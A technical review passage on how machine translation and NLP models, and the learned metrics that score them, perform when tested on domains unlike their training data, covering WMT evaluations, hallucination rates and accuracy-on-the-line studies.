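Müller and colleagues tried several other training methods. Reconstruction, which also trains the system to recover the German sentence from its English translation, reduced hallucinations most. It penalises a translation about kidney patients when the German sentence is about being subtle, because the translation contains no information about subtlety. Average BLEU on the unfamiliar domains rose from 11.7 to 12.5 and the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29%, but the translations became less fluent. If the two sets of ratings were independent samples of 400 sentences each, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of 6.5 points, so this result alone is weak evidence that reconstruction reduces hallucinations.

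Higher BLEU scores didn't always mean more faithful translations. Distillation, which trains a second system on the first system's translations, raised average BLEU to 13.1, more than reconstruction did, but reduced the hallucination rate only to 33%. Its translations were more fluent but not consistently more adequate.

The researchers also tried reranking, which generates 50 translations of each sentence and chooses between them partly by how well the German source can be predicted from each. They set the weight of this criterion using medical text because they assumed no access to the new domains. Weights chosen on the new domains would have been quite different and would have added another 0.5 to 1 BLEU.

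The best combination of methods for German to English averaged 13.2 BLEU on the unfamiliar domains, compared with 35.4 for the system trained on all domains. Better training closed 1.5 points of the original 23.7-point gap, or about 6%.

A later method, *Progressive Translation* (Wang, Liu and Lam, 2023), has the system produce a word-for-word translation, then put those words into English order, and then write the finished sentence. For "Das ist sie", the steps are "That is she", "That she is" and "There she is". The word-for-word step is meant to keep the translation close to the source, because it works the same way in every domain. To keep early errors from spoiling the final sentence, the full version also trains the system to produce the three sequences in every possible order, and then selects the translation that agrees best with the others.

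The full version, trained on 600,000 medical sentence pairs, raised average BLEU on the unfamiliar domains from 11.0 to 12.6 and lowered the hallucination rate from 39% to 30%. A simpler version with only the word-for-word step reached 12.1 BLEU and a 28% hallucination rate. BLEU on medical text fell by at most 0.4, but the system has to generate much more text for each translation.

The method's benefit shrank as training data grew. When Wang and colleagues trained on subtitles, the full version gained 4.3 BLEU on other domains with 200,000 sentence pairs but only 0.9 with 20 million. On subtitles, it gained 0.9 BLEU with the smaller training set and lost 1.6 with the larger one. The method therefore seems most useful for languages such as Romansh, where parallel text is scarce.

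### Small systems trained on one domain

Hallucination rates also depend on the training domain. Wang and colleagues trained another Transformer on 180,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, which cover many subjects in ordinary spoken language. On IT, legal and medical text, 11% of its translations were hallucinations, compared with 39% for the medical system on its four unfamiliar domains. The test sets differed, but the gap suggests that a rate of a third or more is typical of systems trained on narrow, repetitive text, not of neural translation in general.

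All of the systems above are small, and most were trained on a single domain. Translation systems now in use are typically trained on many domains, and increasingly they are language models with extensive pretraining. *Salute the Classic* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an early test of such a model, fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each of the five domains in Aharoni and Goldberg's version. The target drops below are calculated from both sets of scores.

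| From medical text to | Small Transformer, BLEU | Small Transformer, target drop | Llama 2, BLEU | Llama 2, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 18.3 | 40.7 | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| IT | 11.4 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 16.2 |
| Subtitles | 4.3 | 23.0 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Koran | 1.9 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 8.5 |

Pretraining reduced the loss on every domain, by more than half on subtitles but by less than a fifth on law. Some of the test sentences may have been in Llama 2's pretraining text, which would inflate its scores on the unfamiliar domains. Its errors could also be harder to notice. For example, the model fine-tuned on medical text translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident" in a sentence otherwise close to the original. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) still lists domain mismatch among the field's unsolved problems.

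## How reliable are current translation systems and quality scores across domains?

Earlier experiments used medical, legal and subtitle systems, each trained on one known domain. Most translation systems now are general-purpose language models or are built on them, and their pretraining text covers many domains and is largely unpublished. If such a model scores lower on one domain than on another, it may have been trained on less text from that domain, or the text may be harder to translate.

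Scores from Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PAMT*, help separate these explanations. The researchers tested GPT-5, a general-purpose model from August 2025, and a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on parallel text from the tested domains. The table gives scores on BLEU and COMET, a learned metric (a model trained on human quality ratings to score translations).

| Domain | GPT-5, BLEU | Fine-tuned model, BLEU | GPT-5, COMET | Fine-tuned model, COMET |
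|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 54.1 | 56.6 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| Medical | 43.0 | 43.8 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| Subtitles | 23.2 | 26.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Koran | 18.8 | 21.1 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| Literary | 15.0 | 15.8 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

GPT-5 and the much smaller fine-tuned model both score about 14 COMET points lower on the Koran than on laws, and they are within a point of each other on each domain. GPT-5's low score on the Koran is probably not due mainly to unfamiliarity, since a model fine-tuned on such text does no better. The Koran may be harder to translate, its reference translations may be freer, or COMET may be less accurate on it. The comparison is imperfect because a model as large as GPT-5 might gain more from the same fine-tuning.

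The fine-tuned model also did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, outside its training domains. On five other domains, including conversation and e-commerce, it averaged 27.8 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the eight training domains, it averaged 32.9 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.3.

### The 2025 WMT evaluation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were language models and online services. Professional annotators judged translations from four or five domains for half of the 30 language pairs. In most of these pairs they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error and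 its severity, then giving the passage an overall score.

Earlier test sets had become so easy that they could no longer be used to tell good systems apart. The organisers therefore used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality. They also chose recent texts, such as news from February 2025, to reduce the chance that a system had seen them in training.

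Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer versions, did best overall and won in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations were in the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Speech was the hardest domain and literary text the easiest, partly because of how the organisers built the test.

The speech texts were automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and contained transcription errors. Systems could use the original video, but those that worked from the transcript had to translate its errors. Translators corrected the transcripts before writing the Czech references. A low score on speech can therefore reflect poor transcription as well as poor translation.

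The organisers selected difficult documents only for news, speech and social media, because they had too little literary text to choose from. The English literary test consisted of the first two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction website. Its 85 passages share an author, a plot and a set of characters, so they are much weaker evidence about fiction in general than 85 passages from different books would be. Literary text had the lowest BLEU of any domain in Ye and colleagues' scores, but their literary text appears to come from Chinese web novels. Results from one of these literary collections therefore can't be applied to the other.

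WMT25 also included test suites, each testing one kind of difficulty. Across six of them, leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex sentences, specialised terms and grammatical gender in some language pairs. Because these are challenge sets, they don't measure how often such problems affect ordinary text.

### What changed in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system in its 2026 evaluation except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Systems also had to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone or a supplied glossary, and ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. This makes the test more like professional translation, but a system could score lower than in 2025 for ignoring instructions, even if its translations were otherwise just as good.

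An overall average depends on the mix of domains. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, counted 3,277 documents across 16 of the language pairs: 2,090 were spoken, 737 came from social media, 259 from news, 98 from software, 63 from education and 30 from fact-checking. If every document counts equally, speech has 64% of the weight in the average and fact-checking has less than 1%.

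Systems with similar scores on an older test set can score very differently on a newer one. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model from the company Cohere with other systems. On the older WMT24++ test set, Google Translate scored 80.8 and Cohere's model scored 80.6. On the WMT26 test set, Google Translate scored 68.2 and Cohere's model scored 83.6.

The size of that difference is hard to interpret because the metric changed along with the texts. The older scores come from xCOMET, a learned metric, and the newer ones from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate each translation. Cohere had also used GEMBA to select training data, keeping only translations rated above 70. That may have given its model an advantage on GEMBA that would not appear in human ratings. The lead author discloses that he helps organise the WMT evaluation.

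### Specialised text

A good general translation may still use the wrong technical term. In *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested systems on single sentences from software documentation and on chapters from the annual reports of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Each system translated the texts with no glossary, with the correct glossary and with a list of ordinary words paired with their translations. This list served as a control, because any word pair taken from the reference translation reveals part of the answer.

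With the correct glossary, the best systems used nearly all the required terms in the software sentences, but results on finance fell short of that. The two tests differed in more than subject, so the gap doesn't prove that financial language is harder. A software sentence came with one or two glossary entries, while a finance chapter could be 2,000 words long and come with up to 1,000 entries. The software sentences were translated from English into German, Russian and Spanish, and the finance texts between English and Traditional Chinese.

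The scoring was also stricter for documents. If a term occurred four times in the source and the approved translation occurred three times in the output, the system scored 0.75 for that term. In the sentence test, one correct use was enough. A system that alternated between two acceptable translations of a term would therefore lose points on a chapter even if readers understood it.

The 2026 findings, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* conference programme, are titled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". The title fits the 2025 results, in which systems did well when someone had already selected the relevant term entries.

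Ye and colleagues asked whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, handle specialised text better. They compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with four reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All seven date from May 2024 to early 2025, so the results describe models about two years old.

The study covered 15 domains and translation between English and either Chinese or German. For one comparison, DeepSeek-V3 sorted source sentences into five levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had the best COMET score on the easiest level, and a reasoning model had the best score on each of the other four. Those leads were at most 0.2 points. On the hardest sentences, the lead was larger on COMETKiwi, a metric that uses no reference translation, where o1 scored 69.6 and the best non-reasoning model scored 67.6.

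Ye and colleagues compared the best model of each group, which is a weak test of the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are more closely matched, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. R1, the reasoning model, scored lower than V3 on COMET at all five levels.

The evidence on terms and style is also mixed. Terminology accounted for 12.2% of o1's errors and 10.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and style for 29.6% and 29.4% respectively. The researchers treat these shares as a weakness of reasoning models, but o1 made the fewest errors overall. The published counts of minor, major and critical errors add up to about a third fewer for o1 than for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so o1 probably made fewer terminology errors too.

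A separate test supports the researchers' conclusion better. The models translated without a glossary, and the researchers checked whether each translation contained the expected term. The three ordinary models produced it about 38% of the time, and the reasoning models did worse. The test counts a correct synonym as a failure, so the models didn't necessarily mistranslate the other 62% of terms. But a company with an approved vocabulary would often count a synonym as an error too.

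### How a metric learns to score translations

Most of these comparisons depend on automatic scores, and a learned metric is itself a model with a training domain. To train one, researchers collect translations that people have rated. A pretrained multilingual model turns the source sentence s, the translation t and the reference r into vectors, and a small network turns the vectors into a score m(s, t, r). Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

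Σ (m(s, t, r) − h)²,

where h is the human rating and the sum runs over all rated translations. Quality estimation models, such as COMETKiwi, work in the same way but without r.

BLEU has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit to one kind of text. A learned metric can recognise paraphrases, which BLEU can't, but it can also learn shortcuts from its training data. For instance, a metric trained on news may learn that translations with rare words tend to get low ratings, which may not be true in chemistry.

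Developers can't easily train quality estimation models on more domains, because human ratings are scarce and expensive in every domain, even those with plenty of parallel text. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* therefore describes these models as more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation systems are.

### Metrics on unfamiliar text

In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested quality metrics on biomedical translations in 11 language pairs, with errors marked by people. They compared metrics fine-tuned on human ratings with metrics that count matching words or characters and metrics that use a pretrained model without any training on ratings. Agreement with the annotators fell substantially more on the unfamiliar domain for the fine-tuned metrics than for the other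 two kinds. Since all three kinds were tested on the same texts and against the same annotators, this difference suggests that the problem lies in what the fine-tuned metrics learned from the ratings, and not simply in biomedical translations being harder to rate.

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,800 error annotations in three language pairs, covering news, which is in the metrics' training data, and two technical domains, which are not. The same six systems translated every domain, and within each language pair the same people annotated every domain. Earlier studies had often changed the systems or the annotators along with the text, so it was unclear which change had lowered the agreement.

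At first the metrics appeared surprisingly robust, with agreement of up to 0.69 on individual segments. Most of this robustness disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues took into account how much the annotators disagreed with each other. The reason is that a metric can't match an annotator perfectly if the annotator's own ratings contain chance variation. Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and two people's ratings correlate at ρ. Then

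correlation of metric with one annotator = correlation of metric with true quality × √ρ.

In an invented example, a metric correlates at 0.60 with one annotator on both news and chemistry, while two annotators correlate with each other at 0.49 on news and 0.81 on chemistry. The metric's correlation with true quality is then 0.60/√0.49 = 0.86 on news but only 0.60/√0.81 = 0.67 on chemistry. Its correlation with one annotator doesn't show this drop because the annotators are more consistent on chemistry.

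Schmidt and colleagues found such a gap in their chemical texts, where agreement was between 0.78 and 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 among people. They recommend comparing a metric's agreement with human agreement in the same domain, rather than comparing its raw agreement across domains. Averaging several people's annotations raised agreement between annotators by as much as 0.11.

### Systems that score better than they translate

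Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair in the automatic rankings for WMT25, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. It was still strong for its size, and led the category for smaller, openly released models.

The organisers had warned of such errors. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), automatic scores can favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to choose between them. Suppose a system produces 50 equally good translations of a sentence, and the metric's score for each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 4.5 points too high on average, so the system gains those points by choosing that translation, without translating any better. A different metric that makes similar errors will also give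 it inflated scores.

In an extreme case, metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations when Kanojia and colleagues used them to help build substitute references for WMT26. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated each document under various prompts, and the metrics helped to choose the best version. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian texts mistaken for Malay. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The problem affected about 6% of spoken documents and 2% of the rest.

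The researchers checked the metrics against human ratings from WMT25. Over the full set of candidates, three leading metrics agreed closely, but mainly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations people had rated best, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Correlations are always lower when the translations are similar in quality, so these figures don't mean the metrics are useless in general. But a developer choosing between two current systems is usually comparing good translations.

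A quality score does not indicate the same translation quality in all conditions. Kanojia and colleagues report that the best Czech-German translations averaged 98.7 out of 100 with human judges and 0.45 out of 1 on xCOMET, while the best English-Estonian translations averaged 88.9 and 0.56. xCOMET therefore ranks the two language pairs in the opposite order from the human judges.

Training a system on a metric can also pass the metric's weaknesses on to the system. When Cohere trained its model with ratings from a language model as the reward, quality fell in a few languages with little training text. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the drop to the rating model's weakness in those languages, and had to add another round of training to fix it.

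### When the metric is out of domain

Let Q be a system's true quality on a domain and b the amount by which the metric overrates translations there. The metric then reports Q + b, and the source drop it measures is

(Q_source + b_source) − (Q_target + b_target) = true source drop + (b_source − b_target).

If a metric scores news accurately but scores chemistry 5 points too low, a system that translates both equally well will appear to lose 5 points on chemistry. If the metric scores chemistry too high, it can hide a real loss. The target drop is safer because both systems translate the same texts, so the metric's error b cancels out, but only if it is the same for both systems.

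A quality metric may misrank translation systems outside the domain it was trained on. Suppose a system trained on contracts uses the legally correct term where a general system uses an everyday word. A metric trained mostly on news might underrate the specialised system's translation by 6 points. If that translation is really 4 points better, it would score 2 points lower than the general system's.

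*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) reports such a reversal in Russian subtitles containing memes. Some translations came from a model working unaided, and others from a model given an analysis of the meme. Three learned metrics, among the strongest on general translation, tended to rank the unaided translations near the top and the analysis-based ones near the bottom, while the human evaluation ranked them the other way round. The metrics gave higher scores to wording close to the Russian, which is often the wrong way to translate a joke. The material is unusual and the study relied on one human judge, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen elsewhere.

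Researchers working on specialised text can use simpler scores instead of learned metrics. Semenov and colleagues used chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference, partly because learned metrics can be less robust on domains missing from their training data. Human judges are still more reliable, but they need to understand the subject. Kocmi and colleagues chose the WMT25 domains so that annotators without specialist knowledge could evaluate them. As a result, the biggest human evaluation mostly leaves out contracts and drug leaflets, where learned metrics are least well tested.

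## Does a higher in-domain score bring a higher out-of-domain score?

Developers often choose between models by their in-domain scores. The losses described so far don't show that this is a mistake, because scores can fall without changing the order of the models. Suppose models A and B score 90 and 86 on held-out in-domain text. If they score 75 and 71 on out-of-domain text, the in-domain scores overestimated both models' accuracy there, but A was still the right choice. If B scores 79 instead, the developer should have chosen B.

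### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from another domain against its accuracy on held-out data from its training domain. In many of these plots, the points lay close to a straight line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved its point along the same line.

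The line is straightest after a probit transform. This converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the line is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy).

Suppose a = 0 and b = 0.7. An in-domain accuracy of 80% is 0.84 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.59, which converts back to a predicted out-of-domain accuracy of 72.2%. For a model with 90% in-domain accuracy, the prediction is 81.5%. Both models lose accuracy out of domain, but the one with the higher in-domain score still has the higher out-of-domain score.

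A simplified case shows where such a line could come from. Let the inputs with label y (+1 or −1) form a round cloud with centre yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(z), where z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). In the new domain, the centre for label +1 moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The accuracy is now

Φ( (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖ ).

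With many features, a random Δ is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero, leaving a line with slope α/γ. The term can be large if θ and Δ are related. For example, pretraining data may contain information about the new domain, which can put a model above the line. People who build challenge sets choose Δ to make existing models fail, so models with equal in-domain scores can have very different out-of-domain scores.

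The fits were often very close. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models (R² = 0.997). The fit was much weaker for wildlife photographs from new cameras, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

Even a very high R² is little help in predicting which of two models with similar in-domain scores will do better out of domain. Suppose out-of-domain scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models but only 1 point around the regression line. R² is then 1 − 1²/10² = 0.99. If one model's predicted score is half a point higher than another's, and their deviations from the line are independent and normally distributed, the model with the lower prediction will still do better 36% of the time.

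Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In a test on tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation. The linear trend also did not hold when the researchers added a common type of random noise to photographs, or on one version of the wildlife data. All of these experiments used images, so evidence about text has to come from other studies.

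### Effective robustness

If accuracy outside the training domain mostly follows accuracy inside it, a method that raises both may only have made the model better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed measuring effective robustness, the out-of-domain accuracy above what the line predicts:

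effective robustness = out-of-domain accuracy − β(in-domain accuracy),

where β is the prediction from a line fitted to ordinary models. The accuracies of models A and B below come from their paper. The predictions use the invented line with b = 0.7, and model C lies exactly on it.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 75.0 | 72.2 | +2.8 |
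| B | 90.0 | 76.0 | 81.5 | −5.5 |
| C | 96.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| C, with half its answers replaced by coin flips | 73.0 | 69.5 | 66.6 | +2.9 |

Model A has higher effective robustness than model B, but B is slightly more accurate in the new domain. The last row replaces half of model C's answers with coin flips, a trick that *Accuracy on the Line* describes, and assumes two equally common labels. This lowers C's accuracy in both domains but gives it the highest effective robustness in the table.

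Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change a method makes to a model's out-of-domain accuracy. This measure can disagree with effective robustness. Models trained to resist deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but for one common network, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

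### Question answering

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test on text. It uses SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage by selecting words from the passage. The F1 score measures how much the selected words overlap with a reference answer. Miller and colleagues built new test sets from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, following nearly the same procedure as SQuAD's creators. They then tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

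The models' scores on the new Wikipedia passages were close to their original scores, but fell by an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their own scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Harder questions therefore can't explain most of the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon.

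The ranking changed much less than the scores. A linear fit to the untransformed scores had an R² of 0.97 for the *New York Times*, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. The table shows some of the Amazon results.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Loss | Rank on SQuAD | Rank on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 1 | 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT-Large, tuned | 93.3 | 82.5 | 10.8 | 6 | 4 |
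| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 8 | 8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 45 | 43 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 93 | 95 |

SQuAD scores separated strong models from weak ones on Amazon reviews, but they did not identify the best model. Of XLNet and XLNet-123, the model that scored 0.2 points higher on SQuAD scored 4.0 points lower on Amazon.

Better models also lost fewer points out of domain. The fitted line for Amazon has a slope of 1.36, so each additional point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 more on Amazon. But a single curve can produce a shrinking gap near the top of the scale, so the better models weren't necessarily more robust in the sense of lying above the line. On the invented line with b = 0.7, for example, raising the in-domain score from 90% to 95% adds 6 points out of domain, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 7.

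In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 other test sets. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way followed the same trend, whatever their architecture or size. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not raise models noticeably above that trend.

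Prompted models, given a few worked examples or none, did better on the other test sets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with worked examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other test sets. A SQuAD ranking that mixed both kinds would therefore exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning. One likely reason is that fine-tuning fits a model to SQuAD's particular passages and questions. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models' effective robustness fell.

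### Other shapes in other tasks

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain scores depends on the task. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-domain test sets. They varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the share of trainable parameters.

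| Task | Usual relation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis, finding names in text, most tests of toxic comment detection | A straight rising line |
| Question answering | A slow rise, then a faster one |
| Natural language inference | A fall, then a rise |
| Toxic comments altered to fool a classifier | A falling line |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. Shortcuts raise the in-domain score but do little for question answering on other datasets, so scores on those datasets improve late. In natural language inference, relying on word overlap can lower the out-of-domain score until the model learns something better.

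The V-shape in natural language inference is weaker evidence than it looks. In the example the paper highlights, models trained on MultiNLI score between about 28% and 38% on Adversarial NLI, where guessing gives 33%, so the pattern is made up of small movements around chance. A model may also score below chance because it makes the same mistakes as the earlier models that the dataset's sentence pairs fooled.

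The choice of test sets also affects the results, because BOSS favours datasets that cause large drops in score. A T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews, 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to fool a model. BOSS includes DynaSent and leaves out Yelp. Its results therefore reflect performance under difficult domain changes, including on several challenge sets, rather than under the average change in deployment.

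### When the two scores move in opposite directions

Relying more on a shortcut can raise a model's in-domain score and lower its score on the target, as in the earlier example from natural language inference. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in practice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main example was the tissue images from different hospitals, where further training of a single network's last layer often raised accuracy slightly on familiar hospitals while lowering it on the new one.

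They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, two of which contain text. One text task was to sort research paper abstracts into 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period. In-domain accuracy and accuracy on the other period peaked at different stages of training, so a developer who stopped at the in-domain peak, as is common, would have missed the model that did best on the other period. The other text dataset consists of online comments, and its target score is accuracy on the group of comments that the model classifies least accurately. The trade-off there was clear when training changed the whole model and minimal when it changed only the last layer.

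Earlier studies could have missed these patterns if they kept only the version of each model with the best in-domain score, because this discards versions with lower in-domain scores but better results elsewhere. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this by plotting together only the tissue models trained for a fixed time. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-domain scores and very different scores on data from the new hospital.

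They propose that the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain scores depends on the size of the shift. When the shift is small, the two scores rise together. When it is larger, more of the learned cues become misleading, and the relation can disappear or reverse. When it is extreme, no model does well out of domain. They call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how often inverse patterns occur. The ordering fits some published results that they re-examined, in which the two scores moved in opposite directions on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts but rose together on question answering with milder ones.

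Wrong labels in the training data are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of site was linked to the region. With clean labels, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower out-of-domain accuracy. When training stopped short of a perfect fit, the relation stayed positive but weakened.

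The explanation involves nuisance features, which are unrelated to the correct label. To memorise a wrongly labelled example, a model has to use whatever sets that example apart, so it gives some weight to many nuisance features. Suppose a linear classifier gives k of them a weight of at least τ each, and the new domain shifts them against those weights by γ on average. The classifier's score for an input then falls by at least kτγ on average. With 300 features, weights of 0.01 and a shift of 0.5, the score falls by 1.5, enough to turn a correct score of +1 into −0.5 and reverse the predicted label.

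In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, more data raised in-domain accuracy but also added wrong labels for the model to memorise, and out-of-domain accuracy fell. Their experiments used images and simulated data, with far more label noise than a carefully labelled text collection should contain. For text, they are mainly a reason to be careful with automatically collected labels and with training until the model makes no errors on its training set.

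### Does success on one new test set predict success on another?

If in-domain scores can't settle which model is better, researchers can test the models on text from another source, but many studies of generalisation use only one such test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether another test set would give the same result. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, and tested them on seven other inference datasets. They removed all neutral pairs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives average accuracies over three runs for the largest model of each family, trained on SNLI.

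| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B | OLMo2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | −1.9 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 | −16.1 |
| RTE (general entailment) | 70.7 | 70.9 | 0.2 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 58.8 | 66.7 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial NLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 12.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 | 21.9 |
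| PAWS (sentences with rearranged words) | 49.7 | 69.6 | 19.9 |

OPT-30B appears to generalise well when tested only on MultiNLI, but it does no better than guessing on PAWS. It scores much higher than OLMo2-32B on SciTail and much lower on PAWS. When the models were trained on MultiNLI instead, OPT-30B led in-domain, by 89.0% to 87.4%, but OLMo2-32B still did better on PAWS and worse on SciTail.

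These comparisons mix models that differ in many ways. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also looked within training runs, testing each model at several checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training. Scores on two test sets will often rise together simply because the model is learning the task. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve f that predicts the score on each test set d from the in-domain score at checkpoint t, and kept the difference:

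e_d(t) = score on d at t − f_d(in-domain score at t).

This residual resembles effective robustness, but its baseline comes from other checkpoints of the same model, not from other models. The correlation between the residuals for two test sets is called a partial correlation. Suppose a checkpoint scores 4 points above its predicted score on HANS and 3 points below it on PAWS. If other checkpoints follow the same pattern, the partial correlation is negative, and choosing a checkpoint for its unusually high HANS score would tend to lower the PAWS score.

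The partial correlations followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. Correlations were not consistently stronger for larger models, or for models trained on one of the two datasets rather than the other.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. All four OPT models scored within four points of guessing on WNLI, Adversarial NLI and PAWS, so their residuals on these sets may be little more than chance variation. With only 128 training examples, results also varied greatly between runs. For example, OLMo2-32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Training on thousands of examples might give steadier correlations.

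The researchers could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining, though their checks suggested that the models had not simply memorised them. The study also covers only natural language inference and no model above 32 billion parameters. Despite these limits, the results on SciTail and PAWS still conflict, and on both datasets the two largest models differ by much more than the variation between runs.

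### Choosing between models

An in-domain ranking is reasonable evidence of the out-of-domain ranking when the models were trained on the same data in the same way, their scores are far apart, and the new text is an ordinary sample from another source. On SQuAD, BERT-Large led AllenNLP's BiDAF by 15.5 points, and it was also far ahead on Amazon reviews. The ranking is poor evidence when the scores are within a point or two, when it compares fine-tuned models with prompted ones, or when the training data contain strong shortcuts, as MultiNLI does. For example, 100 training runs of the same BERT model scored nearly the same on MultiNLI but differed widely on HANS.

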